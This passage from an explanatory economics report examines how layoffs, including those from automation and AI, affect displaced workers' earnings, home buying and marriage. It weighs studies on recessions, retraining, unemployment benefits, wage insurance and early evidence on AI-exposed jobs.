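Pooling the cohorts without allowing for this could create a false gap. Suppose 65% of the older cohort and 45% of the younger were married at 30, regardless of whether they had lost a job. If the older cohort made up 40% of the displaced group and 60% of the never-displaced group, the shares married would be 53% and 57%. The bias could also run the other way. The older cohort has had more years to lose a job, so fewer of its members remain in the never-displaced group. The larger share of younger people in that group would then hide part of a real gap. Comparing people only with others born in the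 same years avoids both errors.

### How buying a home and marrying delay each other

The April note's findings on housing and marriage may partly reflect the same delay. A couple who want to own a home before they marry will postpone both if one of them spends the deposit during a layoff, and a couple who want to marry first will postpone both if the layoff makes them unsure about marrying. Moving back in with parents could also make both dating and saving harder or easier.

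A second income also makes a home much easier to buy. The laid-off worker in the earlier illustration needed 53 months from the layoff to buy a home on her own. When she starts earning again, after four months, she is $19,500 short of the deposit and saves $400 a month. If a partner joined her then and added $500 a month, they would have the deposit 26 months after the layoff, even if the bank ignored the partner's income. A layoff that ended her relationship would therefore delay the purchase by more than two years, on top of anything it did to her own finances.

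Together, the two findings therefore show less harm than they appear to, because they may measure the same disruption. Displaced workers may have bought homes late because fewer of them had a spouse, or married late because they were saving for a house. Adding the harm from late purchases to the harm from late marriages would count some of it twice. The slower growth in wealth overlaps with both.

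Looking at whether people had married or bought a home before the layoff would separate the effects on marriage and home buying better than comparing only married people. The displaced workers who managed to marry are probably the ones who recovered fastest, so comparing only married people would make the effect on home buying look too small. If displaced workers who were already married also bought late, money or caution must have delayed them, because they already had a spouse. If people who already owned a home before the layoff still married less, the wait for a house can't be the reason. Few people in their late twenties already own a home, so the results for that group would probably be imprecise.

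### Marriage and welfare

A lower chance of being married does not necessarily make people worse off. Some people who lost a job will have missed a marriage they wanted, while others will have avoided a bad one or lived happily with a partner without marrying. In areas with more robots, women who were married or living with someone were more likely to have a higher-educated partner. Anelli and colleagues interpreted this as women becoming more selective when they depended less on a man's income. Some of the divorces may also have happened because women could now afford to leave.

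The evidence of harm to children is stronger. The average decade's rise in Chinese imports increased the share of children living in poverty by 0.6 percentage points, and a shock of the same size to men's jobs alone increased it by 2.1 points. Fewer marriages alone can't explain the increase, because lost wages would have made many of those families poorer even if every couple had married.

To judge what the adults themselves lost, researchers would need to know whether those adults had wanted to marry and how satisfied they were with their lives afterwards. The marriage rate alone can be misleading. For example, it rose where imports eliminated women's factory jobs, and some of those women may have married because they could no longer support themselves.

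## Who recovers better, and what softens the damage

The average loss was nearly 10 points of earnings growth, but losses varied widely between workers. Lichtenberg reported that in the April note, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as other technology-displaced workers. In the earlier example of a worker on $60,000, the average loss was $33,000 over the decade. If half of all displaced workers belonged to a group that lost half as much as the rest, each member of that group would lose $22,000 and everyone else $44,000.

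Young Americans are more likely than older ones to have a degree, and graduates tend to live in cities, so being young, educated and urban doesn't necessarily halve the loss three times. If Mei and Rindels compared city dwellers with everyone else without accounting for education, some of the apparent advantage of living in a city would come from having a degree.

### Why some workers lose less

Mei and Rindels attributed the smaller losses to flexibility. Younger workers changed occupation more readily and moved into more analytical jobs, where new technology tends to help people do their work. Workers who had spent less time in the job they lost also did better. In the October note, quoted by Lichtenberg, Mei said this was likely because their skills were "less occupation-specific and therefore more transferable".

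The travel agent in the earlier example had ten years' knowledge of fare rules and booking codes, and was paid more for it. A colleague with two years at the agency has less to lose, since her pay is closer to what a hotel or an insurer would offer a newcomer. If she is younger, she also has more time to benefit from learning a new trade. A course that raises pay by $2,000 a year is worth $70,000 to someone with 35 working years left and $20,000 to someone with ten. If she lives in a city, she may also be able to change occupation without moving.

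The effect of changing occupation depends on the new job, so this explanation need not conflict with Braxton and Taska's finding that workers who changed occupation suffered most of the extra loss from technological change. An agent who goes to work in a scripted call centre has moved down, but one who becomes a sales analyst has not. Younger workers and graduates presumably make more of the upward moves.

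Longer-serving workers also have more pay to lose. Men under 50 who lost a job they had held for at least three years lost future earnings worth an average of $77,557 (in 2000 dollars), and men with longer tenure lost more, according to *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Young workers have had less time to build tenure, so part of their advantage may come from short tenure rather than age.

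Older workers are also less likely to find another job. The Labor Department surveyed Americans who had lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in it. Lichtenberg reported that by January 2026, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 had found work again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Some of the older group will have chosen to retire.

### Why the young can lose less pay and still buy later

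Younger workers lose less pay than other technology-displaced workers, yet Mei and Rindels reported the housing and marriage effects for people displaced between 25 and 35. These findings are compatible because the marriage gap is relative to people who never lost a job. For example, if a layoff left a 28-year-old earning 4% less than she otherwise would and a 50-year-old earning 8% less, the 28-year-old would have done better than the 50-year-old but worse than her friends who kept their jobs.

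Age also matters because by 50 there is usually little left for a layoff to delay. None of the press accounts report that the effects on housing or marriage were larger for people displaced earlier in life, so the April note isn't evidence that layoffs hurt the young more in these areas.

The earnings figure is also a ten-year total, whereas a laid-off worker can spend a deposit in a few months. In the earlier illustration, a buyer who spent $8,000 of her savings during a layoff and then returned to her old pay still bought 20 months late. A young worker could make up all her lost pay by 40 and still have bought her first home later than her friends.

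Some of the ways young people protect their pay may also delay home buying and marriage. Salvanes, Willage and Willén (2024), in *The Effect of Labor Market Shocks across the Life Cycle*, studied people who had lost jobs for reasons outside their control. According to the working-paper version, those at the start of their careers invested in education and moved to new local labour markets. Those in mid-career had fewer children and changed their family plans, and those near the end stopped working for good. Going back to college in another city may help a 28-year-old earn more at 38, but she will probably have spent her savings and may have left a relationship behind. Mei and Rindels's early-career group probably includes people making both kinds of adjustment.

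### Job loss in a recession

Technology-displaced workers fell further behind other displaced workers if they lost their jobs in a recession. Lichtenberg reported that the gaps in the risk of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force (neither working nor looking for work) each grew by 5 percentage points, and that the gap in time out of work grew by about three weeks. That last gap is usually about a month, so in a recession it would be about seven weeks.

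Three more weeks without pay would delay the purchase in the earlier illustration by about four months. The buyer was spending $2,000 of savings a month while out of work and could save only $400 a month afterwards, so replacing three weeks of spending would take her three and a half months. This is only arithmetic, as the published recession figures cover work, not home buying or marriage. Nearly all the recession evidence for the early-career group must come from 1990–91 and 2007–09, the two recessions when many of the survey members were between 25 and 35.

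Other displaced workers also do worse in a recession, so these gaps understate how much a recession hurts people who lose their jobs. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years of their former earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years. For someone who earned $60,000 a year, those losses come to $84,000 and $168,000.

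The totals cover 20 years and count later losses for less. If $\ell_t$ is the loss in year $t$, the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{20} \frac{\ell_t}{1.05^t}$$

so $10,000 lost in the tenth year counts as about $6,100. The men had all spent at least three years at firms with 50 or more employees, so they probably lost more than a typical 27-year-old in Goldman's surveys would. Their losses were also much more common in bad years. The share of such men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs rose from 1.9% in 1980 to 5.0% in 1983.

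Losing a job does more damage in a recession partly because employers can be choosier when unemployment is high. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* presents a model in which hiring standards in skilled occupations rise during a recession. A bookkeeper who could have found another office job in a good year might then have to take less skilled work.

### Why automation layoffs cluster in downturns

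Recessions also affect when technology takes jobs. Lichtenberg reported that the share of Americans in routine jobs, which Joseph Briggs found had dropped in four recessions, held steady while the economy was growing and never recovered. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu had similarly found, in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, that essentially all the job losses in routine occupations happened during downturns.

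In 2025, Mei and his colleague David Mericle cited a common explanation, that "companies use recessions to restructure and streamline their workforce". Replacing clerks with software temporarily disrupts an office, and a company loses less business from the disruption when it has few customers. A hypothetical company is deciding whether to buy software that would save $100,000 in wages over the software's useful life.

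| | Good year | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the software | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit lost in four weeks of disruption | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost | $130,000 | $70,000 |
| Wages saved | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Result | $30,000 loss | $30,000 gain |

The software works equally well in both years, but installing it benefits the company only in the recession. When business recovers, the company already has the software and no longer needs the clerks.

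Job advertisements from around the 2007–09 recession are consistent with this account. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2018) found that employers raised their skill requirements more in the metropolitan areas that the recession hit hardest. The increases lasted until at least the end of 2015 and coincided with more investment in equipment. They were largest in routine office occupations, where pay also rose relative to other work.

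According to the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, employers' job requirements stayed high after local economies recovered, mainly at the firms that had raised them early in the recovery. If employers had asked for more only because they had so many applicants, they should have relaxed their requirements as applicants became scarce. Most of the increase also came from firms asking for more skill in the same occupation. Hershbein and Kahn pointed out that when such changes come all at once, many people's skills lose value at the same time. If the changes came gradually, fewer people would be competing for retraining and new jobs in any one year.

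Briggs estimated that employment in the 25 occupations he examined fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. An occupation that would have shrunk by 25% with steady unemployment would therefore shrink by about 37% if unemployment rose by three points. Zhao reported that a 1% productivity gain from technology temporarily raised unemployment across the whole economy by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points if unemployment was already increasing.

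American employers laid off only 1% of their workers in September 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Goldman does not forecast a recession in 2027 and expects AI displacement to have a larger effect in the years after that. Briggs's theory predicts few layoffs in a growing economy, but layoffs would also be low if AI were going to displace few people, so the next recession should provide better evidence.

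### Retraining

Mei and Rindels highlighted retraining as a way to reduce the harm. Workers who took part in vocational or technical programmes within three years of losing their jobs had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the next decade, Lichtenberg reported. They were also 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. Wallace quoted Mei and Rindels as writing that retrained workers "tend to move up the occupational ladder" into jobs that technology is less likely to automate.

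For someone who earned $60,000 before the job loss, 2 more percentage points of pay growth add $1,200 a year by the end of the decade. That would close about a fifth of the gap between technology-displaced and never-displaced workers. The lower risk of unemployment could matter more to someone hoping to buy a home, since a second layoff can use up a deposit she has just rebuilt.

But people who choose to retrain may differ from those who don't. A course is easier to finish with savings or a partner's income to live on, and people in poor health are less likely to enrol. Suppose that people with good professional contacts have a 25% risk of renewed unemployment, people without them have a 50% risk, and training has no effect. If 70% of trainees have good contacts and only 30% of the others do, the average risk is 32.5% for trainees and 42.5% for the others, a 10-point gap due entirely to contacts.

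The groups would have to differ greatly before training to explain the whole gap, so training may account for some of it. The comparison could also understate the benefit of training, because someone who finds a good job within a week has no reason to take a course, which leaves some of the most employable workers in the group that didn't train. Mei and Rindels could have adjusted for education, earlier pay and family background, but surveys record little about determination or contacts.

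The research company Mathematica ran a randomized trial that enrolled people at federally funded American job centres from 2011 to 2013, including many who had been laid off. Chance decided who was offered money for training, so the groups should have been similar at the start. Mathematica reported in 2017 that access to this money had not raised earnings within 30 months, compared with job-search help and counselling alone. Many people without the funding found training elsewhere, so the trial was a weak test of training itself. It also covered a much shorter period than the ten years in Goldman's figures.

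Trials of some more selective programmes had better results. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed trials of programmes that prepared low-wage workers for jobs in particular industries and found large, lasting earnings gains. The programmes screened applicants and provided support alongside the training, so we can't infer from the results what an ordinary evening course would do for a displaced typist. Good training could plausibly explain Goldman's 2 points of extra wage growth, but the 10-point fall in unemployment risk is probably partly due to who enrolled.

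### Unemployment benefits and mortgages

Unemployment benefits could protect a deposit more directly than training could. If the buyer in the earlier illustration had received an extra $3,600 during her layoff and kept that much more of her savings, she could have bought nine months sooner. Research on benefits and housing has mostly examined whether people keep homes they already own.

The economists Joanne Hsu, David Matsa and Brian Melzer estimated that federal extensions of unemployment benefits prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures between 2008 and 2013, two-thirds more than the two main federal mortgage-relief programmes combined. According to the American Economic Association's *Home security* (2018), they compared states that paid different amounts and found that raising a state's maximum regular benefit by $3,600 prevented 13% of the average increase in missed mortgage payments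 after a layoff.

Kessler (2019) reran the analysis in *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?* and challenged that conclusion. Many states tie their maximum benefit to average wages (32 did in 2003, counting Washington, DC), so benefits rise when the local economy is doing well. Laid-off people are also less likely to miss mortgage payments in a strong local economy, whatever their benefits. When Kessler accounted for this, the estimated effect shrank by nearly 65% for regular benefits and by over 40% for the federal extensions. Neither remaining effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

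The effect may still be real, since the estimates pointed towards fewer missed payments and it would be surprising if extra cash never helped anyone pay a mortgage. But the 1.3 million figure is too uncertain to rely on. It also ignores any effects on the wider economy, as *UI Benefit Expansions and Local Financial Distress* points out, because it comes from multiplying the estimated effect on individuals by the size of the benefit extensions.

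Benefits might also make it easier to get a mortgage. *Positive Externalities of Social Insurance*, an earlier version of research by Hsu, Matsa and Melzer, found that where benefits were more generous, lenders gave low-income households at risk of a layoff more access to credit and lower interest rates. However, Arslan, Degerli and colleagues found that generous benefits lead households to save less and take on more mortgage debt. Some people may therefore buy sooner but have less saved if they lose their jobs.

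### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when someone finds work. Wage insurance starts then, and pays part of the difference if the new job pays less than the old one. A federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to international trade paid up to half the difference for up to two years. With old pay $W_0$ and new pay $W_1$, the most it paid in a year was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(W_0 - W_1)$$

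Someone who had earned $60,000 and took a job at $48,000 could receive $6,000 a year. The payment makes a lower-paid job more attractive, so people will probably accept work sooner, but they might also settle for worse jobs.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms. Only workers aged 50 or over could get the insurance, partly because policymakers expected retraining to help older workers less. People just under and just over 50 are otherwise much alike, so a jump in employment at that age would show the insurance's effect. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so the researchers measured the jump among workers whose firms had applied to the trade programme and been refused, and subtracted it.

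Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. Excluding the insurance payments, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more over four years than workers just under the age limit, a difference of 26%. They went back to work about three months sooner and did not end up in worse jobs. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, reported that the extra taxes eligible workers paid and the unemployment benefits they didn't claim covered the programme's cost.

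Wage insurance's advantage over training may be smaller in the long run. Workers under 50 in the trade programme got mandatory training and extended unemployment benefits. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of records from Virginia, found that wage insurance and training might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

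Hyman and colleagues noted that a Canadian randomised trial of wage insurance found only modest effects, even though the insurance covered 75% of the gap between workers' old and new pay. Participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few claimed the money. In the American programme, more than 40% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. A scheme's details may therefore matter as much as its generosity. A national programme might also work less well than a small one, because employers who knew the government would top up low pay could offer less.

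The payment would be small for the average worker in the April note. Someone who went from earning $60,000 to a job paying 3% less would get at most $900 a year. Returning to work sooner would help more. In the home-buying illustration, cutting the time without pay by one month would bring the purchase forward by six months. But the American evidence comes from people around 50, and a 28-year-old may respond differently.

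### Losses across countries

Earnings losses after a layoff differ between countries, as we would expect if policy strongly affects them. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to employment records from seven European countries. Earnings fell least in Denmark and Sweden and three times as much in Italy, Spain and Portugal, with France and Austria in between. Losses were larger in southern Europe mainly because displaced workers there were less likely to find another job.

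The VATT Institute for Economic Research (2022), a Finnish institute involved in the study, said that labour market policies could reduce these differences. But Denmark and Portugal differ in many other ways, including the kinds of firms people work for and how easy it is to find a job, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of job-placement services.

This evidence partly supports Wilkins, who objected that the word "scarring" makes the result of policy sound natural. The best support comes from wage insurance, because workers who lost their jobs in the same layoffs had very different earnings over the next four years depending on which side of the program's age limit they fell. However, displaced workers lost earnings in all seven European countries, and Yakymovych found large extra losses for routine workers even in Sweden, so policy can probably reduce the harm a good deal but not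 eliminate it. None of these studies tested mandatory severance pay, taxes on automation or giving workers a say in how a company is run, all of which Wilkins suggested.

They also did not show that any programme helped displaced workers buy a first home or marry. The foreclosure research covers people who already owned homes, and the American wage insurance research covers people around 50. To study home buying, researchers could use credit records to see when people laid off between the ages of 25 and 35 took out their first mortgage, and compare states with different benefits. They would need to account for local economic conditions, as Kessler did. Credit records don't reliably show who is married, so a similar test for marriage would need tax records or a large survey.

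## Whether the findings carry over to AI

The first data on people who lost AI-exposed jobs resemble the April note's findings on how long workers take to find another job. But the data cover too short a period to show anything about home buying or marriage.

### The October note

According to Lichtenberg, Mei found that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs. Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies. The April note had also found an extra month of searching.

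Workers aged 35 and over who lost jobs to technology took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger group also went through fewer temporary jobs and were less likely to hold a second job alongside the new one. That steadier work history should help them get a mortgage. But in the earlier home-buying illustration, even three extra weeks without pay delayed the purchase by about four months.

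The data came from the Labor Department's survey of displaced workers, which is conducted every two years as part of a larger household survey. Mei analysed more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, or about 1,500 for each year. By the latest interviews, in January 2026, someone who lost a job in January 2025 had had a year to find another, but someone who lost one that November had had only two months.

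The figure for unemployment after a year is therefore less certain than the figure for the extra month. Suppose that 500 of the people displaced in 2025 had held AI-exposed jobs and 1,000 had not, and that only the earliest quarter of each group had been out of their old jobs for about a year. With 125 people in one group and 250 in the other, the margin of error on the difference in their unemployment rates would be about 10 percentage points, as large as the reported effect. Including job losses from 2023 and 2024 would give a bigger sample, but AI was less capable then and probably caused fewer of those losses.

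Unfinished searches also make it harder to measure how long people take to find work. If one person finds a job after four weeks, another after eight, and a third is still looking after 20, the two finished searches average six weeks, but the average for all three will be more than ten. Statistical methods can allow for unfinished searches, but they can't show how people displaced a few months ago will fare in their second year.

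Nobody can know yet whether these workers will buy homes late. A worker displaced at 25 in January 2025 won't turn 35 until about 2035. The household survey also samples addresses and does not follow people who move, so most people drop out of it when they buy a first home. The two longitudinal surveys behind the April note won't help either, because their youngest members turned 41 in 2025. Repeating the early-career findings for AI will require a different source, such as credit or tax records.

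### AI exposure and the cause of a layoff

The survey counts people as displaced if their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. None of these categories shows whether technology caused the job loss. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 44% of displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years lost them because the employer abolished the position. A translator whose employer switched to AI would probably give that reason, as would one whose employer closed the translation department to save money.

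Employers' explanations suggest that AI accounts for few layoffs. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 in which the company named AI as the reason (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is less than 3% of the 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 to 2025, and some of the 208,000 layoffs came after that period. The count omits layoffs that companies made because of AI without saying so, and it may include some that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

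Layoff announcements vary too much to be a good measure of AI's effect on office work. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI's usefulness did not change that much in five months, so the swing probably reflects a few large announcements and changes in how companies explain their decisions.

Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, quoted the economist Jed Kolko, who listed pandemic over-hiring, remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as examples. A programmer hired in the 2021 boom and laid off in 2025 might have lost the job even without AI.

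A comparison with earlier years would help show whether the extra month is new. If people who lost programming and accounting jobs in 2018 already took three weeks longer than others to find work, only about one week of it would be new. Mei's data begin in 2016, so they allow this comparison.

Other studies of workers exposed to AI have found little effect. Rinehart cited Ryan Nunn of Yale's Budget Lab, who saw "no strong evidence of impacts as of yet" in American employment data in May 2026. He also cited Danish research on 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, which found that chatbots had not measurably changed pay or employment. The Danish surveys were done in 2023 and 2024, before AI could do many of the tasks it does now, so the American result is more relevant to the October note.

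### The Labor Department's displaced-worker survey

The survey's published results cover everyone who lost a job, whatever their exposure to AI. Except in the first row, the table covers people who had held the job for at least three years.

| | January 2024 survey | January 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People displaced in the previous three calendar years | 6.3 million | 7.4 million |
| Share working again | 65.7% | 66.1% |
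| Share unemployed | 16.1% | 18.3% |
| Share earning at least as much as before | about 62% | about 49% |

The last row covers people who moved from one full-time job as an employee to another. More people were losing jobs, and those who found new ones were more likely to take a pay cut, but the chance of being back at work had hardly changed. Older workers were the least likely to be back at work, and only 38.6% of those aged 65 and over were.

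The fall from 62% to 49% is consistent with displaced workers moving into worse jobs, but AI is only one possible cause. The earlier survey covered 2021 to 2023, when employers were competing for staff and prices were rising quickly. If the comparison doesn't adjust for inflation, matching an old salary was easier in those years.

Results by occupation don't show office workers doing worse than everyone else. Among people displaced from sales and office jobs, 69.2% were working again, compared with 65.3% from management and professional jobs and 65.2% from service jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described these rates as little different. However, the share of displaced professionals who were unemployed rose to 20.4%. These groups are broad enough to combine telemarketers with shop assistants, so they could easily hide a problem limited to the occupations most exposed to AI.

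### Why AI's effects could be similar or different

The best reason to expect a similar pattern with AI is that occupational downgrading doesn't depend on which technology causes it. AI could make a paralegal's knowledge less valuable at every law firm at once, as online booking did with travel agents' knowledge.

AI-exposed workers may start in a better position. Digital Applied's *AI and Jobs in 2026* (2026), a marketing company's guide, cited an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that workers in the most exposed jobs earn 47% more than unexposed workers. Higher pay makes it easier to save a deposit before a layoff. Many exposed workers also have degrees, and in the April note, graduates were among the workers who lost less.

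But Mei and Rindels attributed those smaller losses partly to moves into analytical jobs, and AI can now do a good deal of analytical work. A bookkeeper who lost her job to accounting software in 1995 could retrain as a financial analyst, but by 2027 that job would also be exposed to AI.

AI may also threaten the lower-level jobs that displaced workers take. The travel agent in the earlier example ended up in a call centre. Goldman Sachs now puts customer service representatives and telemarketers among the occupations that AI is most likely to displace, along with programmers, accountants and legal assistants. If she loses the call-centre job too, she could use up her savings for a house deposit a second time.

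AI can also lower people's pay without displacing them. In a Goldman Sachs podcast, Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used taxi drivers as an example. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of their work, knowing the streets, so many more people could drive for a living and wages fell. Spelling checkers instead automated the easy part of proofreading, leaving fewer but better-paid proofreaders. A taxi driver whose income falls may also delay buying a home, but a study of displacement would count that driver as never displaced.

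How fast AI spreads matters because people displaced at the same time compete for the same jobs. Thompson expects AI to spread much more slowly than its abilities improve, since companies must first give it the right information and make it cheaper than the staff. Lichtenberg reported that 25.0% of American workplaces used AI in the latest Census Bureau figures, still a minority but 2.3 percentage points more than companies had predicted six months earlier.

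Thompson also thinks workers will see the change coming and prepare for it. There is some reason for doubt, because people in the displaced-worker survey who received written notice of a layoff were no more likely to be working again than people who didn't. However, several years' warning would allow someone to retrain or save, which a few weeks' notice does not.

The findings on marriage could carry over to AI less well than the findings on pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's on average. In the research on Chinese imports, marriage became less common where men lost factory jobs and more common where women did. If AI mainly displaces women and couples respond the same way, the marriage rate could rise. But couples may respond differently now that more women are the main earner, so we can't assume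 that either pattern will hold.

### Jobs that young people never get

A study of displaced workers leaves out people who were never hired, and there may be many of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP, which covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

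If young people's employment in exposed occupations had also risen by 10%, it would have gone from 100 to 110. It went to 89 instead, so the shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{89}{110} \approx 19\%$$

Total employment among young people fell by only 1.9%, since jobs in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. The 19% figure therefore does not mean that 19% of young people are out of work because of AI. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

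The shortfall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than other young workers. The October note covers only people who lost a job, not those who were never hired, which explains how it could find younger displaced workers coping fairly well while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found young people falling behind.

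It is still unclear how much of the shortfall AI caused. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrank to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, and to 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when they also allowed for interest rates and remote work. A general slump in graduate hiring would produce this result, but so would AI if it mainly replaces work that requires a degree. In that case, comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates would remove part of AI's real effect.

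The strongest evidence that AI reduced young people's employment comes from how people used it. Employment fell where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, but not in the same way where they used it for help with their work. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain that difference. However, the gap was smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, and occupations exposed to AI already had different employment trends during the pandemic. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the research, describes the results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

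A late start can delay a home purchase without any layoff. Someone who starts with no savings and saves $500 a month needs 38 months to reach the $18,900 deposit in the earlier illustration. A graduate who spends a year looking for her first proper job reaches it a year later. If she settles for lower-paid work and saves $400 a month, she needs another nine or ten months. Economists have generally found that people who graduate in a recession earn less for years afterwards, but AI might reduce entry-level hiring for longer than a recession does.

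These missing jobs would also distort a future version of Goldman's study. A graduate who never gets hired as a programmer has no recorded displacement, so she would be counted in the never-displaced group. Suppose that at age 35, 60% of never-displaced workers who got a normal start in their careers own a home, compared with 50% of displaced workers. If a fifth of the never-displaced group never got a start in their field, and only 50% of them owned homes, the group's homeownership rate would be 58%. The measured harm from displacement would fall from 10 points to 8 because people who had not lost jobs were doing worse.

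### Goldman's estimates of scale

In August 2025, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman estimated that AI could displace 6% to 7% of American workers if employers adopted it widely, with a possible range of 3% to 14%. By June 2026 Briggs had raised the estimate to about 9%, or 15 million people over ten years, and he repeated that figure in October. Lichtenberg reported that Briggs expected slower hiring to reduce employment by a further 3%.

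Both estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. Briggs said on the Goldman podcast that he combined this with the historical relationship between productivity gains and displacement. His figures imply that each 1% gain in productivity displaces 0.60 of every 100 workers, up from between 0.40 and 0.47. The higher estimate therefore doesn't reflect a forecast of more powerful AI. In a narrower estimate, Goldman Sachs found that only 2.5% of employment would be at risk if existing uses of AI spread across the economy.

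Fifteen million people over ten years is 1.5 million a year. The Labor Department counted about 2.5 million displaced workers a year from 2023 to 2025, so AI could increase displacement by about 60% if none of the 15 million would have lost their jobs otherwise. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu told the same podcast he expected net job losses of less than 2% to 4% over five years. He thought later losses could be larger if companies kept investing in AI that replaces workers instead of AI that helps them.

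Goldman's monthly figure measures net job losses, so an electrician's new job at a data centre lowers it without helping a laid-off copywriter. The estimate of 16,000 net jobs lost a month came from a statistical comparison of occupations, not a count of people. Goldman Sachs said the true effect was probably smaller because the estimate didn't fully include hiring to build data centres. By the end of May, its figure had fallen to about 11,000, mainly because of that construction work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*).

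It might seem possible to multiply these numbers by the April findings to forecast how many people will miss out on a home or a marriage. For home ownership at 35, the calculation would be

$$\text{fewer homeowners} = N \times s \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of people AI displaces, $s$ is the share of them aged 25 to 35, and $d$ is the difference in home ownership that displacement causes. The published accounts of the April note give no value for $d$, or for the equivalent figure on marriage.

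$N$, the number of displaced workers, is also not well known. Goldman's own estimates range from 3% to 14%, or about 5 million to 23 million people. $N$ can't be calculated from the monthly figures, because a job that an employer never creates reduces employment without displacing anyone. Even if both numbers were known, the result would not be a forecast for the whole country, because when a displaced worker can't afford a house, someone else usually buys it.

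### Temporary unemployment and lasting losses

Goldman expects the economy to absorb displaced workers. Briggs said in the podcast that the United States creates about 30 million jobs a year and loses about 29 million, and that technology has driven around 85% of job growth over the past 80 years. eWeek's *Goldman Sachs* reported a forecast that unemployment would rise temporarily by about half a percentage point.

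Such a small rise is consistent with 15 million displaced workers because they would not all be out of work at once. If 9% of workers lose their jobs over ten years, that is 0.9% a year. If each takes six months to find another, the share out of work at any time is

$$0.9\% \times 0.5 = 0.45\%$$

Displacing the same number of people in two years would raise it to 2.25%, even if nobody took longer to find work. Timing therefore matters a lot, and Briggs's research on past technology suggests that many of the job losses will cluster in recessions.

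The unemployment rate doesn't measure whether displaced workers' new jobs are as good as their old ones. If 90 out of 1,000 workers lose their jobs to AI and all later find others, unemployment returns to its old level. In the earlier example, a never-displaced worker earned $72,000 after ten years and a technology-displaced worker earned $66,000. If those figures applied here, average pay would be $71,460, less than 1% below what it would have been if nobody had lost a job. A small rise in everyone else's pay would bring the average back up, even though the 90 displaced workers would still be earning $6,000 a year less.

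Goldman's optimism about the economy is compatible with its pessimism about displaced workers, partly because new jobs can go to different people. If a company opens an office in Texas and hires recent graduates there while a 50-year-old administrator in Ohio retires early, total employment can recover even though she is no longer working.

### Early evidence on home buying and marriage

Most of the direct evidence linking AI to home buying comes from surveys about fears and plans. *3 in 5 Americans Fear AI Could Replace Jobs*, by the property company Redfin, reports a survey of 4,000 people, which found that about three in five Americans feared AI could replace jobs and make homes harder to afford. Redfin's chief economist, Daryl Fairweather, told Fortune (2026) that the threat of AI layoffs was a major part of the anxiety holding buyers back. Her explanation is plausible, but Redfin asked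 people what they expected to happen to affordability, not whether they had put off buying a home.

A second survey, Redfin's *Over One-Third of American Workers Are Delaying or Canceling Major Purchases* (2026), came closer to measuring behaviour. It found that 30% of workers were delaying a major purchase because of their feelings about job security, and 7% were cancelling one. But 16% had already bought something sooner for the same reason, and another 17% planned to. People worried about losing a job may hurry to get a mortgage while they still have a salary to qualify with.

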